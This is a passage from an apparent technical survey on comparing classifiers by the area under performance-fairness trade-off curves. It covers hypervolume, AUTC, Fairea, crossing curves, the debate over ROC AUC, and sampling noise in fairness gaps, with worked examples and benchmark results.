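| UTKFace | 0.846 / 0.444 | **0.888** / 0.258 | 0.748 / 0.156 | 0.820 / 0.156 | 0.858 / **0.101** |
| Adult | 0.724 / 0.480 | 0.755 / 0.351 | 0.649 / 0.431 | 0.785 / 0.253 | **0.801 / 0.251** |
| COMPAS | 0.819 / 0.221 | **0.841** / 0.216 | 0.644 / 0.366 | 0.760 / 0.172 | 0.816 / **0.140** |

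The two scores rank FairBiNN and GFB differently on UTKFace and COMPAS. FairBiNN has the larger hypervolume there because its curve extends to smaller gaps, but some of its settings give much worse models than any of GFB's. A developer who can test every setting and keep the best might prefer FairBiNN on those datasets, while one who needs every setting to work would prefer GFB.

GFB has the best mean inverted hypervolume in every comparison, but the evidence for its lead is weaker than the means suggest. On Adult, it leads FairBayes by only 0.0015, with standard deviations of nearly 0.03. On CelebA, YOTO has the better median across seeds, and GFB has the better mean only because YOTO did very badly in some runs. Sakata and Fukuchi also selected the GFB and FairBayes models by hypervolume on validation data but the EPO and YOTO models by loss, so comparing GFB with FairBayes is fairer than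 comparing it with EPO or YOTO.

### Normalising the axes

Karl and colleagues recommend rescaling each objective to run from 0 to 1, since objectives on very different scales can bias a comparison. Sakata and Fukuchi do this by setting the worst value that any method reached in any run to 0 and the best to 1. They place the reference point outside the resulting unit square by a margin of $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the largest number of frontier models that any method produced in a run. With ten settings, $N$ is at most 10, so the margin is at least one ninth.

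Rescaling an axis does not change which method has the larger hypervolume on a given dataset, provided the reference point is rescaled too, because every area is multiplied by the same factor. It can change a ranking by DTO, because it changes the relative lengths of diagonal distances. Normalisation affects the hypervolume ranking on a dataset only when it moves the reference point relative to the results, as it does when the margin is a fixed fraction of the observed range. It also matters when scores are averaged over datasets, because without it the datasets with the widest range of gaps have the most influence on the average.

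When the ranges are taken from the observed results, adding a method can change the scores of the others. Over the ranges in the running example, 0.60 to 1.00 for fairness and 0.30 to 0.82 for accuracy, the normalised hypervolumes with no margin are 0.596 for A and 0.620 for B. Suppose a third method joins the comparison, and its fairest model has an accuracy of only 0.10. This widens the accuracy range and raises A's score to 0.708 and B's to 0.726, although neither method has changed. Scores normalised this way are therefore comparable within one paper but not between papers.

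Sakata and Fukuchi varied their margin from 1/2 down to 1/80 of the observed range. The hypervolume rankings stayed the same on CelebA and Adult and changed only slightly on the other two datasets. This suggests that the choice of margin matters little, but they never moved the reference point inside the observed range, where the ranking of A and B reverses.

### AUTC: counting only accuracy above a constant classifier

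Xian and colleagues build the floor, the range and the weights into their score, the area under the tradeoff curve (AUTC). The curve has the fairness gap $u$ on the horizontal axis, and its height $T(u)$ is the accuracy available with a gap of at most $u$. Straight lines connect the models, and the curve stays flat beyond the most accurate one.

The first step is to subtract the base rate $b$, the accuracy of the constant classifier, so that only accuracy above this level counts towards a model's score. This makes scores on different datasets easier to compare. In the Adult data, about 75 per cent of people earn below the threshold, so a model with an accuracy of 0.85 is only about 40 per cent of the way from the constant classifier to a perfect one.

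The next setting is a cutoff $v$, the largest gap that counts. Without it, the flat extension can decide the result. For example, suppose an invented method E has an unmitigated model with an accuracy of 0.90 at a gap of 0.40. Its mitigation does nothing, so its only other options are mixtures with the constant classifier. At a gap of 0.20, E has an accuracy of 0.60, far below A's 0.74. But the flat part covers more than half the range of gaps from 0 to 1, and E is 8 points more accurate than A or B there, so a plain area would rank E first.

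The last ingredient is a penalty exponent $\gamma$, which gives smaller gaps more weight. The weighted area is

$$\int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,\max(0,\,T(u)-b)\,du.$$

Dividing it by the largest value it could take, with perfect accuracy at every gap, puts the score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\gamma+1}{(1-b)\,v^{\gamma+1}} \int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,\max(0,\,T(u)-b)\,du.$$

For A, with a base rate of 0.30, a cutoff of 0.40 and an exponent of 0, the area above the floor is 0.270 − 0.120 = 0.150. The largest possible area is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.280, so the AUTC is 0.536. Other choices give:

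| Cutoff | Exponent | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.667 | **0.686** |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.536 | **0.554** | 0.429 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.371 | **0.418** | 0.214 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.423 | **0.455** | 0.286 |

With an exponent of 1, the weight falls linearly from its maximum at a gap of zero to zero at the cutoff, so three quarters of the weight is on gaps below half the cutoff. This weighting increases B's lead over A from 0.018 to 0.032 because B's best models have small gaps.

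About 44 per cent of the weight now falls on gaps below 0.10, where every option from A or B involves the constant classifier. More than half of B's weighted lead comes from this region. Subtracting the base rate removes the constant classifier's accuracy from the score, but the line leading down to it still adds to the score. AUTC with a high exponent therefore gives the most weight to the part of the curve that is least usable for someone who cannot randomise decisions.

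The cutoff also depends on which classifiers are compared. For each dataset and fairness measure, Xian and colleagues set it to the gap of the most accurate classifier among those built from language-model outputs. On Adult, the cutoff is 0.177 for demographic parity and 0.083 for equalized odds; on the biographies, it is 0.090 and 0.490, respectively. Adding a more accurate classifier with a different gap would therefore change the cutoff and every existing score. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the cutoff for a weighted gap in false positive rates is only 0.007, so the score depends on differences of a few thousandths.

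### What AUTC showed about language-model classifiers

Xian and colleagues needed a single score because they had many curves to compare. They wanted to build fair classifiers from commercial language models whose internals users can't access. They prompt the model for the probability of each combination of outcome and group for a given person, then train a small fair classifier on those probabilities. On the Adult dataset, this replaces 97 columns of data with four probabilities per person.

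They tested GPT-4o and three open models with each of three mitigation methods on five datasets. They also trained these methods on the open models' internal representations, which have thousands of dimensions, and on the original columns of the three tabular datasets. This gave up to 24 combinations per dataset, each run with five seeds. They calculated AUTC with an exponent of 1.

The mitigation methods generally scored higher than the line formed by mixing the unmitigated model with the constant classifier. Classifiers built on the elicited probabilities scored higher than those built on the open models' internal representations, and sometimes higher than those trained on the original data. More capable language models tended to produce higher scores.

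The training sets were deliberately small, with 2,000 people for Adult, which favours an approach with few input features. In a further experiment with between 100 and 20,000 people, the elicited probabilities had the highest AUTC below about 1,000 people. Their AUTC then levelled off, and the original columns overtook them. With the most data, the internal representations scored highest. The best approach therefore depends on the amount of training data, even when the score, its cutoff and its weighting are fixed.

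Xian and colleagues also tested whether the classifier needs the language model's prediction of a person's group. Leaving it out lowered AUTC in nearly all cases, with exceptions on COMPAS, the biographies and CivilComments. On COMPAS, the language model predicted race poorly, with a balanced accuracy of about 66 per cent, so leaving out its predictions removed little information. On the biographies, the predicted occupations alone revealed the person's gender with a balanced accuracy of about 88 per cent, so the gender prediction added little.

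### Fairea: the area above randomly altered predictions

A method can narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* that this is hard to detect when papers report changes in fairness and performance separately. Hort and colleagues designed the Fairea benchmark to test for it.

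Fairea takes the unmitigated model's predictions and overwrites a random share of them with one fixed label. As the share grows from 0 to 100%, accuracy falls towards that of a constant classifier and the gap falls to zero. The resulting points form a baseline, and a method below it does worse than random overwriting. If a method above the baseline gives up some accuracy for fairness, its score is the area enclosed by the baseline and the vertical and horizontal lines through the method's operating point.

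Overwriting a random share of predictions is the same as mixing the model with a constant classifier. If the fixed label is the largest class, Fairea's baseline is therefore, on average, the straight line that Xian and colleagues use to represent no mitigation. In the running example it drops 1.3 points of accuracy for every point of fairness. The area is then a triangle, and for an operating point at a height $d$ above the line it is

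$$\frac{d^2}{2 \times 1.3}.$$

At a fairness of 0.70, A's model is 0.11 above the baseline and scores 0.0047, while B's is 0.09 above it and scores 0.0031. At a fairness of 0.90, B scores higher, with 0.0203 to A's 0.0111. Fairea scores one operating point at a time, so the choice of setting can still decide the winner. Squaring the height also exaggerates differences. At 0.90, B's height above the baseline is about a third greater than A's, but its score is nearly twice A's.

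The baseline is still a useful check, because many methods do less well than they are meant to. Chen and colleagues applied 17 methods to eight tasks, using 11 performance metrics and four fairness metrics. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53 per cent of cases and significantly improved fairness in 46 per cent. They made both worse in 25 per cent. No method had the best trade-off in every case, and the most successful one outperformed the others in 30 per cent of cases.

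The table below lists the choices built into each score. "Staircase" means that only trained models count, and "lines" means that random mixtures count too.

| Score | Axes | Reference or floor | Range | Joining rule | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-PFC | Accuracy, fairness score | Zero on the vertical axis | Between the ends of the curves | Lines | Equal for every requirement |
| Hypervolume, Saini and colleagues | Error or 1 − AUC, fairness gap | Both equal to 1 | Whole unit square | Staircase | Equal over the square |
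| Hypervolume, d'Alosio and Moussa | Accuracy, demographic parity gap | Worst observed values plus 0.5 | Everything better than the reference | Staircase | Extra for the extreme models |
| Hypervolume, Du and colleagues | Classification and fairness losses | (2, 1), order unstated | Everything better than the reference | Staircase | Extra for one end of the curve |
| Hypervolume, Sakata and Fukuchi | Accuracy and demographic parity gap, normalised | Just beyond the worst observed values | Observed range plus a margin | Staircase | Some extra for the extreme models |
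| Inverted hypervolume | As in the row above | Just beyond the best observed values | Observed range plus a margin | Rectangles towards the best corner | Set by the poorest models |
| AUTC | Accuracy, fairness gap | Accuracy of a constant classifier | Gaps from 0 to the cutoff $v$ | Lines | $(v-u)^{\gamma}$, more for small gaps |
| Fairea | Performance, fairness gap | Line of randomly altered predictions | One operating point | None | Square of the height above the line |

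## What can be concluded when curves cross or nearly coincide

Comparing two classifiers by area ranks one above the other unless the areas are exactly equal. The ranking's usefulness depends on whether one curve lies above the other throughout, the curves cross, or they nearly coincide.

### One curve above the other

Method D, from the comparison of reference points, had no models at the two ends of the curve. With the shared unmitigated model and the constant classifier added, its curve runs through (0.60, 0.82), (0.70, 0.80), (0.80, 0.78), (0.90, 0.70) and (1.00, 0.30). D is 2, 3 and 4 points more accurate than B at fairness levels of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and equally accurate at the ends.

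D's area is 0.284 and B's is 0.275. AUC-PFC gives every fairness requirement the same weight, but D would win with any other weights too. Let $\Delta(f)$ be D's accuracy minus B's at a required fairness of $f$, and let $w(f)$ be any positive weight. The weighted areas differ by

$$\int \Delta(f)\,w(f)\,df.$$

$\Delta(f)$ is positive between the two ends and nonnegative at them, so the integral is positive whatever the weights are. D is therefore the better method whether most users need a little fairness or a lot.

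Some scores give no weight to part of the range, as AUTC does beyond its cutoff. Such a score could turn D's win into a tie if it gave no weight to any requirement where D leads, but it could not put B ahead. Moving the reference point of a hypervolume cannot put B ahead either, because the curves now share both ends.

### Curves that cross

ROC curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explains that people usually compare classifiers that perform similarly, and two similar curves are unlikely to stay in the same order throughout. Hand cites a study of ten datasets in which one classifier dominated all the others on only one dataset.

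The curves for A and B cross once, at a fairness of 0.767, where both methods have an accuracy of 0.76. A's lead over B at the five levels of fairness is 0, 2, −1, −6 and 0 points of accuracy. Between fairness levels of 0.70 and 0.80, the lead falls in a straight line from 2 to −1, so it reaches zero two thirds of the way along.

The area between the curves is 0.0017 to the left of the crossing, where A leads, and 0.0067 to the right, where B leads. B's lead in AUC-PFC is the difference between these areas, 0.005.

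Different weights can reverse that result. Suppose every requirement below the crossing has a weight of $k$ and every requirement above it has a weight of 1. A's lead is then

$$k \times 0.0017 - 0.0067,$$

which is positive when $k$ is above 4 and negative when it is below 4. The same argument works for any two curves that cross. If the first method leads by a total area of $P$ in some places and trails by a total area of $N$ in others, it wins when the places where it leads have more than $N/P$ times the weight of the rest. Each method therefore wins under some positive weighting. A method can win under all of them only if its curve is never below the other.

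If users' requirements are evenly spread, about 42 per cent of users fall below the crossing. A would have the better average if more than 74 per cent fell below it and the users on each side were still evenly spread.

A is the better choice for someone whose fairness requirement is below 0.767, however large B's total lead is. At a requirement of 0.70, A classifies 80 of 100 cases correctly and B classifies 78. B's six-point lead at 0.90 doesn't help this person, who would lose at least 14 points of accuracy by using the model that produces it.

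The curves cross at a different point if random mixtures of models are unacceptable. Each curve is then a staircase instead of straight lines between trained models, and A leads only up to a fairness of 0.70. At a fairness requirement of 0.75, A's best trained model has an accuracy of 0.74 and B's has 0.75, although the straight lines put A ahead by half a percentage point. A lender who has to use a single trained model should therefore switch from A to B at 0.70.

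### Reporting a crossing

A difference in area contains none of this information, so a comparison of crossing curves needs a few more numbers. They take little extra work:

1. Give both curves the same range, the same ends and the same joining rule.
2. At every level of fairness where either curve has a model, subtract one method's accuracy from the other's.
3. Find each pair of neighbouring levels, $f_1$ and $f_2$, between which the difference changes sign from $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_2$. With straight lines, the curves cross at $f_1 + (f_2 - f_1)\,\Delta_1/(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2)$.
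4. Add up the area between the curves separately for each stretch between crossings.
5. Report the largest vertical difference in each stretch. With straight lines, it always occurs at one of the levels from step 2.

For A and B, the report would be:

| | A leads | B leads |
|---|---|---|
| Required fairness | 0.60 to 0.767 | 0.767 to 1.00 |
| Signed area | +0.0017 | −0.0067 |
| Average lead in accuracy | 1.0 point | 2.9 points |
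| Largest lead in accuracy | 2 points, at 0.70 | 6 points, at 0.90 |

Swapping the axes doesn't change the signed areas, but it changes the share of requirements for which each classifier wins. When users set a minimum fairness, A wins for 42 per cent of the range. When they set a minimum accuracy, A wins only between 0.76 and 0.82, about 12 per cent of the range. A's largest lead is then 5 points of fairness, at a required accuracy of 0.80, and B is never more than 4.3 points fairer than A. A report should put the measure for which its readers have a requirement on the horizontal axis.

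Some papers compare methods by the share of the range over which each curve leads, instead of by area. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020) treats a method as better if its curve is closer to the ideal corner over most of the range. This rule ignores the size of each lead, so it can rank methods differently from the area. If the comparison of A and B stopped at a fairness of 0.90, A would lead over 56 per cent of the range, but B would still have the larger area, 0.227 to 0.225. Neither rule is enough to determine which method a user with a known requirement should choose.

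### Curves that nearly coincide

Suppose that two curves never differ by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ in accuracy. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted averages cannot differ by more than $\varepsilon$ either:

$$\left|\int \Delta(f)\,w(f)\,df\right| \;\le\; \int |\Delta(f)|\,w(f)\,df \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is half a point, choosing the better method improves accuracy by at most half a point. Which method has the larger area then hardly matters, and it makes sense to choose the one that takes less compute to train or is easier to explain.

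Two curves can have nearly equal areas without nearly coinciding. If A's accuracy at a fairness of 0.90 rose from 0.60 to 0.65, A and B would both have an area of 0.275. The curves would still cross at a fairness of 0.767, with an area of 0.0017 between them on each side, and A would still be 2 points more accurate at a fairness of 0.70. The report should therefore include the largest vertical difference between the curves, which is the test for near coincidence.

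That test can be too strict where the curves are steep. A loses 3 points of accuracy for each point of fairness gained between 0.90 and 1.00, so a curve that differs from it by only one point of fairness could differ by 3 points of accuracy. Checking the horizontal difference as well avoids mistaking a small difference in fairness for a large difference between methods.

How close two curves must be to count as equivalent depends on the use, but a tolerance finer than the measurement error would be pointless. As an example of such error, Taufiq and colleagues got two visibly different curves from the same model by testing it on different splits of the data.

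Two curves can also lie close together while one extends further. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* reports that its method and an earlier one, LAFTR, had close curves on the Adult data and on Dutch census data, but that its own method reached fairer models. Saini and colleagues say that a larger hypervolume can indicate a wider range of trade-offs and often indicates a front closer to the best achievable one. An area score combines these two advantages, but the wider range is useful only to someone who needs it.

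### DADV and A-ADV on BIOS

Han and colleagues say in *Fair Enough* that one cannot call a method better than another if their curves intersect anywhere. From the plotted curves on BIOS, they judge A-ADV better than the other three methods "under most conditions", but its curve crosses the other methods' curves. After computing the areas, they conclude that DADV is slightly better than A-ADV overall, by 44.5 to 44.0.

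The reconstructed curves show where that half point comes from. Accuracy is on the horizontal axis, as it seems to be in the published scores, so the leads are measured in points of fairness. The areas are again multiplied by 100.

| Required accuracy (%) | Method ahead | Area between the curves | Largest lead in fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 45 | A-ADV | 0.14 | 1.9 points |
| 45 to 68 | DADV | 0.55 | 4.8 points |
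| 68 to 73 | A-ADV | 0.08 | 5.6 points |
| 73 to 81 | DADV | 0.19 | 4.5 points |

The curves for A-ADV and DADV cross three times and have nearly equal areas under them. But the curves do not nearly coincide, since each method leads by about 5 points of fairness at some accuracy levels. At a required accuracy of 69.7 per cent, A-ADV has a fairness of 78.8 and DADV 73.2. At 80 per cent, DADV has about 65 and A-ADV about 61.

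DADV's lead between 45 and 68 per cent accuracy is larger than its net lead over the whole range, and it depends heavily on one DADV setting, with an accuracy of 61.8 and a fairness of 88.6. A-ADV has no listed model with an accuracy between 37.9 and 69.7, so its curve there consists of random mixtures. An A-ADV user who cannot randomise would have to use the model at 69.7 for any required accuracy in that gap, which would increase DADV's advantage at 61.8 to nearly 10 points of fairness. A user who needs an accuracy above 70 per cent can ignore this part of the curves.

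The area therefore shows only that DADV was slightly fairer on average over an even spread of required accuracies, and it may not be better at a particular one. The result does not contradict the rule about intersecting curves, because using the area adds the assumption that users' required accuracies are evenly spread.

In the reconstruction, A-ADV leads over only about 38 per cent of the accuracy range, which is hard to reconcile with "most conditions". However, the reconstruction includes only the models chosen by the seven selection rules, and the full curves may cross elsewhere. Variation between seeds could also move or remove a crossing, since the fairness of A-ADV's model at 69.7 has a standard deviation of 7.7 points.

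### The dispute over ROC curves

Statisticians had already argued about what the area under a curve averages over. Crossing ROC curves were a familiar problem by 2009, when Hand argued that the area under them (AUC) had a deeper fault that would remain even if the curves never crossed.

The argument starts from the costs of mistakes. Let $c$ be the cost of treating a negative case as positive, and $1-c$ the cost of missing a positive one. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that minimises the total cost is $c$ itself. When nobody knows $c$ in advance, one can average the minimum cost over a distribution of plausible values. Hand showed that the AUC amounts to such an average, with

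$$\text{average loss} = 2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC}),$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of the two classes. But the distribution of $c$ in this average is the distribution of the classifier's own scores.

Suppose a logistic regression gives most loan applicants a probability near 0.2, while a random forest gives most of them a probability near 0.5. The first model's AUC then mainly reflects its losses when $c$ is near 0.2, and the second's mainly reflects its losses when $c$ is near 0.5. But the cost of a bad loan does not depend on which model assessed the applicant. Hand compares this to measuring people with rulers whose units depend on each person's height.

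AUC can imply very different distributions of misclassification costs for different classifiers. In one of Hand's examples, two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied probability that the two kinds of mistake are equally costly is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other. Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of $c$ for every classifier and by default gives most weight to moderate values. Of two logistic classifiers compared on a small set of bank customers, one had the better H measure (0.038 to 0.035) and the other had the better AUC (0.591 to 0.567).

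Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They pointed out that Hand's result assumes users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users do not know how to find it, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on test data. They instead drew $c$ evenly between 0 and 1, picked a case at random, and used its score as the threshold. The expected loss is then

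$$2\pi_0\pi_1(1-\text{AUC}) + \frac{\pi_0^2+\pi_1^2}{2}.$$

This also falls linearly as the AUC rises, but here the cost distribution is the same for every classifier. They also showed that the H measure is a variation on an existing score, the area under the cost curve, and argued that Hand's default weights were no less arbitrary than even weights.

Under their interpretation, the threshold does not depend on the costs, so even a classifier that ranks every case correctly has an expected loss of 1/4 when the classes are equally large.

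Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) accepted in their response, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure …?*, that the AUC can be coherent when an outside constraint sets the threshold. For example, a clinic might have the resources to investigate only a fixed proportion of patients, and the threshold that selects this proportion will differ between classifiers. But if the proportion is unknown, the AUC treats every proportion, from almost no patients to almost all, as equally likely, which they considered unsuitable for most real problems.

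In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) agreed that the derivation by Flach and colleagues is correct, but rejected the idea that even weights represent ignorance. They called even weights a strong assumption that people make without realising it. For example, someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million would not want to flag 90 per cent of the population.

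In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend different measures for different kinds of decision. They recommend the AUC when there is a fixed but unknown number of places to fill. For independent decisions with uncertain costs, they recommend scores that average losses over the same costs for every classifier, and they derive versions limited to a plausible range of costs. For example, a doctor considering a biopsy might care only about thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent.

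### What carries over to performance-fairness curves

Hand's main objection does not apply to AUC-PFC when users have a fairness requirement. A requirement of 0.75 has the same weight for A as for B, and it comes from outside the classifier, like the clinic's limit on investigations, so AUC-PFC does not need a repair like the one by Flach and colleagues. The objection does not apply to AUTC either. Its weights are uneven, but Xian and colleagues use the same exponent and cutoff for every method in a comparison.

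The weights differ if each method is averaged over its own range. Suppose A's curve stopped at its fourth model because nobody had added the constant classifier. A's average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90 would be 0.75, compared with 0.6875 for B from 0.60 to 1.00. A would appear to lead by about 6 points only because its average excluded the strictest fairness requirements, those above 0.90.

Hand's objection also returns if users have a price instead of a requirement. Suppose someone would give up $\lambda$ points of accuracy for one point of fairness, and picks the model with the highest value of

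$$\text{accuracy} + \lambda \times \text{fairness}.$$

A point on a sloping line is the best choice only if $\lambda$ equals the steepness of the line. A's four lines have slopes of 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0, so spreading fairness requirements evenly puts a quarter of the weight on each of these values of $\lambda$. If we skip B's second model, half the weight falls on 0.35 and a quarter each on 0.9 and 3.6. The same even spread of requirements therefore implies different values of $\lambda$ for the two methods. Hand showed that, except in special cases, two classifiers cannot have the same weights on both the misclassification costs and the error rates.

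The solution is to fix the weights on whichever quantity the user actually has. A lender whose policy sets a maximum gap has a requirement, and the area under the curve averages over requirements. A lender willing to trade accuracy for fairness at some rate should compare the best value each method offers at that rate:

| Price of a point of fairness, in points of accuracy | A's best model (fairness, accuracy) | B's best model (fairness, accuracy) | Better method |
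|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | (0.70, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.75) | A |
| 1.0 | (0.80, 0.74) | (0.90, 0.66) | B |

Method A is better when the exchange rate between performance and fairness is between 0.2 and 0.5, and B is better between 0.5 and 3.6. Outside these ranges, both methods give the same model. If the rate is uncertain, which method is better depends on how the plausible rates are distributed. A has the better average value if they are spread evenly from 0 to 0.7, and B does if the range is 0 to 1.

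Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) report this kind of crossing in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness …*. They score a classifier as

$$\alpha \times \text{F1} + (1-\alpha) \times (1 - \text{average fairness gap}),$$

and mark the value of $\alpha$ at which an unmitigated logistic regression overtakes each version of their method, GEG. On multi-class datasets, it overtakes the version trained for demographic parity at about 0.83, the version trained for two fairness definitions at 0.9, and the version trained for equalized odds close to 1. An $\alpha$ of 0.83 corresponds to a price of about 0.2, so the unmitigated model beats even the weakest version only for someone who values a point of fairness at less than a fifth of a point of F1. These crossings come from scores combined across datasets, and the result for a single dataset can differ. On the Crime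 data, for example, the unmitigated model is on the Pareto frontier.

The criticism of even weights does apply to AUC-PFC, which gives requirements above 0.90 the same weight as any others, even though neither A nor B has a useful trained model in that range.

Flach and colleagues' point about imperfect choices also applies here. The area assumes that each user finds the best option on the curve, but choosing with validation data does not guarantee this. Recomputing the signed areas from the pessimistic test fronts would show whether a method keeps its lead when users miss the best option.

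## Checking whether a difference in area is more than noise

B's area is 0.005 larger than A's, but even two equally good methods would almost never have exactly equal measured areas. Both areas are computed from accuracies and fairness scores measured on a finite test sample, and another sample would give different scores. Training with different random seeds would also produce different models. A team may have tried more settings for one method than for the other, and keeping only the best measured points raises a curve.

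These errors need different remedies. A larger test set makes each score more precise, but training with new seeds could still produce different models. Running more seeds doesn't help if one method had a more thorough search.

### Why fairness is the noisier axis

Every test case counts towards accuracy. The equal opportunity gap uses only the positive cases, divides them between the groups, and subtracts one estimate from another. If the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ positive cases and true positive rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

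$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

With 500 positive cases in each group and rates near 0.8, the standard error is 0.025, so the 95 per cent margin is about 0.05. If those 1,000 cases are half of the test set, an accuracy near 0.80 has a margin of only 0.018. An error of 5 points in fairness is large compared with the accuracy differences between A and B, which are 2, 1 and 6 points at their three middle models. The margin depends most on the size of the smaller group, and it rises to 0.08 with 900 positive cases in one group and 100 in the other.

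The effect on the area depends on how steep the curve is. If a model's measured fairness moves by a small amount $\delta$, the trapezoid area changes by

$$\delta \times \frac{a_{i-1}-a_{i+1}}{2},$$

where $a_{i-1}$ and $a_{i+1}$ are the accuracies of its two neighbours. For A's model at a fairness of 0.90, the neighbours have accuracies of 0.74 and 0.30, so the factor is 0.22. One standard error in that model's fairness moves A's area by 0.0056, which is more than B's whole lead. One standard error in its accuracy moves the area by only 0.0011.

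Benchmark results show the same imbalance. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers without bias mitigation ten times on each dataset, using different data splits and seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations in percentage points, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Dataset | Cases | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
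| German credit | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 14.5 ± 11.6 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 11.5 ± 4.7 | 19.7 ± 6.0 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 7.9 ± 2.9 | 14.2 ± 3.1 |
| ACS income | 195,665 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 3.4 ± 0.6 |

On Adult, the equal opportunity gap varies more than eight times as much as accuracy, even with 45,000 people in the dataset.

Noise also biases the measured gap upward, because the gap is an absolute value. If the two groups' true positive rates were equal, the measured gap would average about 0.02 with 500 positive cases per group, and the fairness score would average 0.98 instead of 1. The bias is largest for the fairest models and for the smallest groups.

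Chance inflates the gaps between groups more in smaller samples, which probably explains a pattern in Han and colleagues' results on BIOS. For every model that their seven selection rules picked, fairness was higher on the test data than on the validation data, by up to 13 points, while accuracy differed by about a point at most. The validation set was less than half the size of the test set. Selection should have the opposite effect, at least under the rules that favour fairness, because they pick models that look fair on the validation data. Some cells are tiny even in the test set, which should contain only about one female rapper from a less wealthy country. With one person in a cell, the true positive rate can only be 0 or 1.

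### One model, two curves

Taufiq and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a single trained network that takes the penalty weight as an input. They held out 2,000 people from the COMPAS data, split them at random into two sets, and drew the network's curve on each. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve had clearly larger gaps than the other. A reader who thought the curves came from two methods would have judged one method better, although both curves came from the same network.

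They then drew a third curve, which was truly worse, from a network trained for only 20 passes through the data instead of up to 1,000. To distinguish real differences from noise, they built a confidence band around the best achievable curve, which gives the smallest gap that any model of a given type can reach at each accuracy. Both curves from the fully trained network fell within the band, and the third fell outside it, with larger gaps.

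The two edges of the band rest on different arguments. Suppose a model has a measured accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.20, and that the held-out data put its true accuracy at 0.78 or more and its true gap at 0.25 or less, each with 97.5 per cent confidence. Both bounds then hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence. If they hold, an accuracy of 0.78 is achievable with a gap of at most 0.25, because this model achieves it, so the smallest achievable gap at that accuracy is no larger than 0.25. This limit is valid even if the model is badly trained, though it will then be loose.

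The other edge is harder to establish, because knowing that this model's gap is at least 0.15 does not rule out a better model with a gap of 0.10. One has to subtract the amount by which the model's gap exceeds the best achievable gap, and nobody knows that amount. Taufiq and colleagues estimate it as the largest amount by which any of the separate models they trained to check the network beats the network. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, this shortfall shrinks as the training data grow. In a real application, though, the edge is only as reliable as the estimate.

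They tried four methods for computing the intervals on accuracy and the gap. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities hold for any sample size but give wide intervals. In the example with 500 positive cases per group, Hoeffding's inequality gives the gap a margin of about 0.12 instead of 0.05. The normal approximation and the bootstrap, which resamples the data, give narrower intervals that are only approximately right. With all four methods, they work with the signed difference between groups and take absolute values at the end, which avoids the bias near zero.

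They then checked seven mitigation methods against the band on Adult, COMPAS, the CelebA face images and the Jigsaw comments, using three fairness measures. Each row of the table covers the classifiers that one method produced at different settings.

| Method | Worse than the band | Within it | Better than the band | Worse, allowing for the classifier's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 51% | 3% | 20% |
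| RTO (adjusts outputs after training) | 35% | 65% | 0% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 66% | 0% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 79% | 0% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 85% | 1% | 11% |
| KDE-fair (penalty on a smoothed gap) | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Separately trained models | 2% | 98% | 0% | 2% |

The last column uses a stricter test for calling a classifier worse. A classifier's accuracy and gap are also estimates, so Taufiq and colleagues allowed for error in its favor on both and checked whether it was still worse than the best achievable trade-off. For adversarial training, this cut the share of classifiers counted as worse by more than half. Many of its apparent failures could have been noise, but a fifth of its classifiers still counted as worse.

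A result within the band is weaker evidence than one outside it, because a small test set makes the band wide. On COMPAS, where about 600 people were available to build the band, none of the adversarial classifiers was worse than the band. On Adult, where about 4,900 were available, between 64 and 100 per cent of them were worse. The method may work better on COMPAS, or the COMPAS band may be too wide to show that it performs poorly.

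In one of the paper's tables, 80 per cent of the separately trained models on COMPAS also fall beyond the better edge of the band for equalized odds with bootstrap intervals, even after the adjustment for the network's shortfall. The accompanying text says the network did better than those models, so the figure may be a misprint. If it is correct, that edge of the band failed in this case.

The band has two limitations for comparing areas. It compares each classifier with the best achievable curve, so two methods can both lie within it even when one is clearly better. Its 95 per cent confidence level also applies to one point at a time, whereas an area depends on the whole curve. To cover 40 points at once, one can divide the permitted error rate by 40, which makes each interval about 1.4 times as wide under Hoeffding's inequality.

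### How much data a frontier needs

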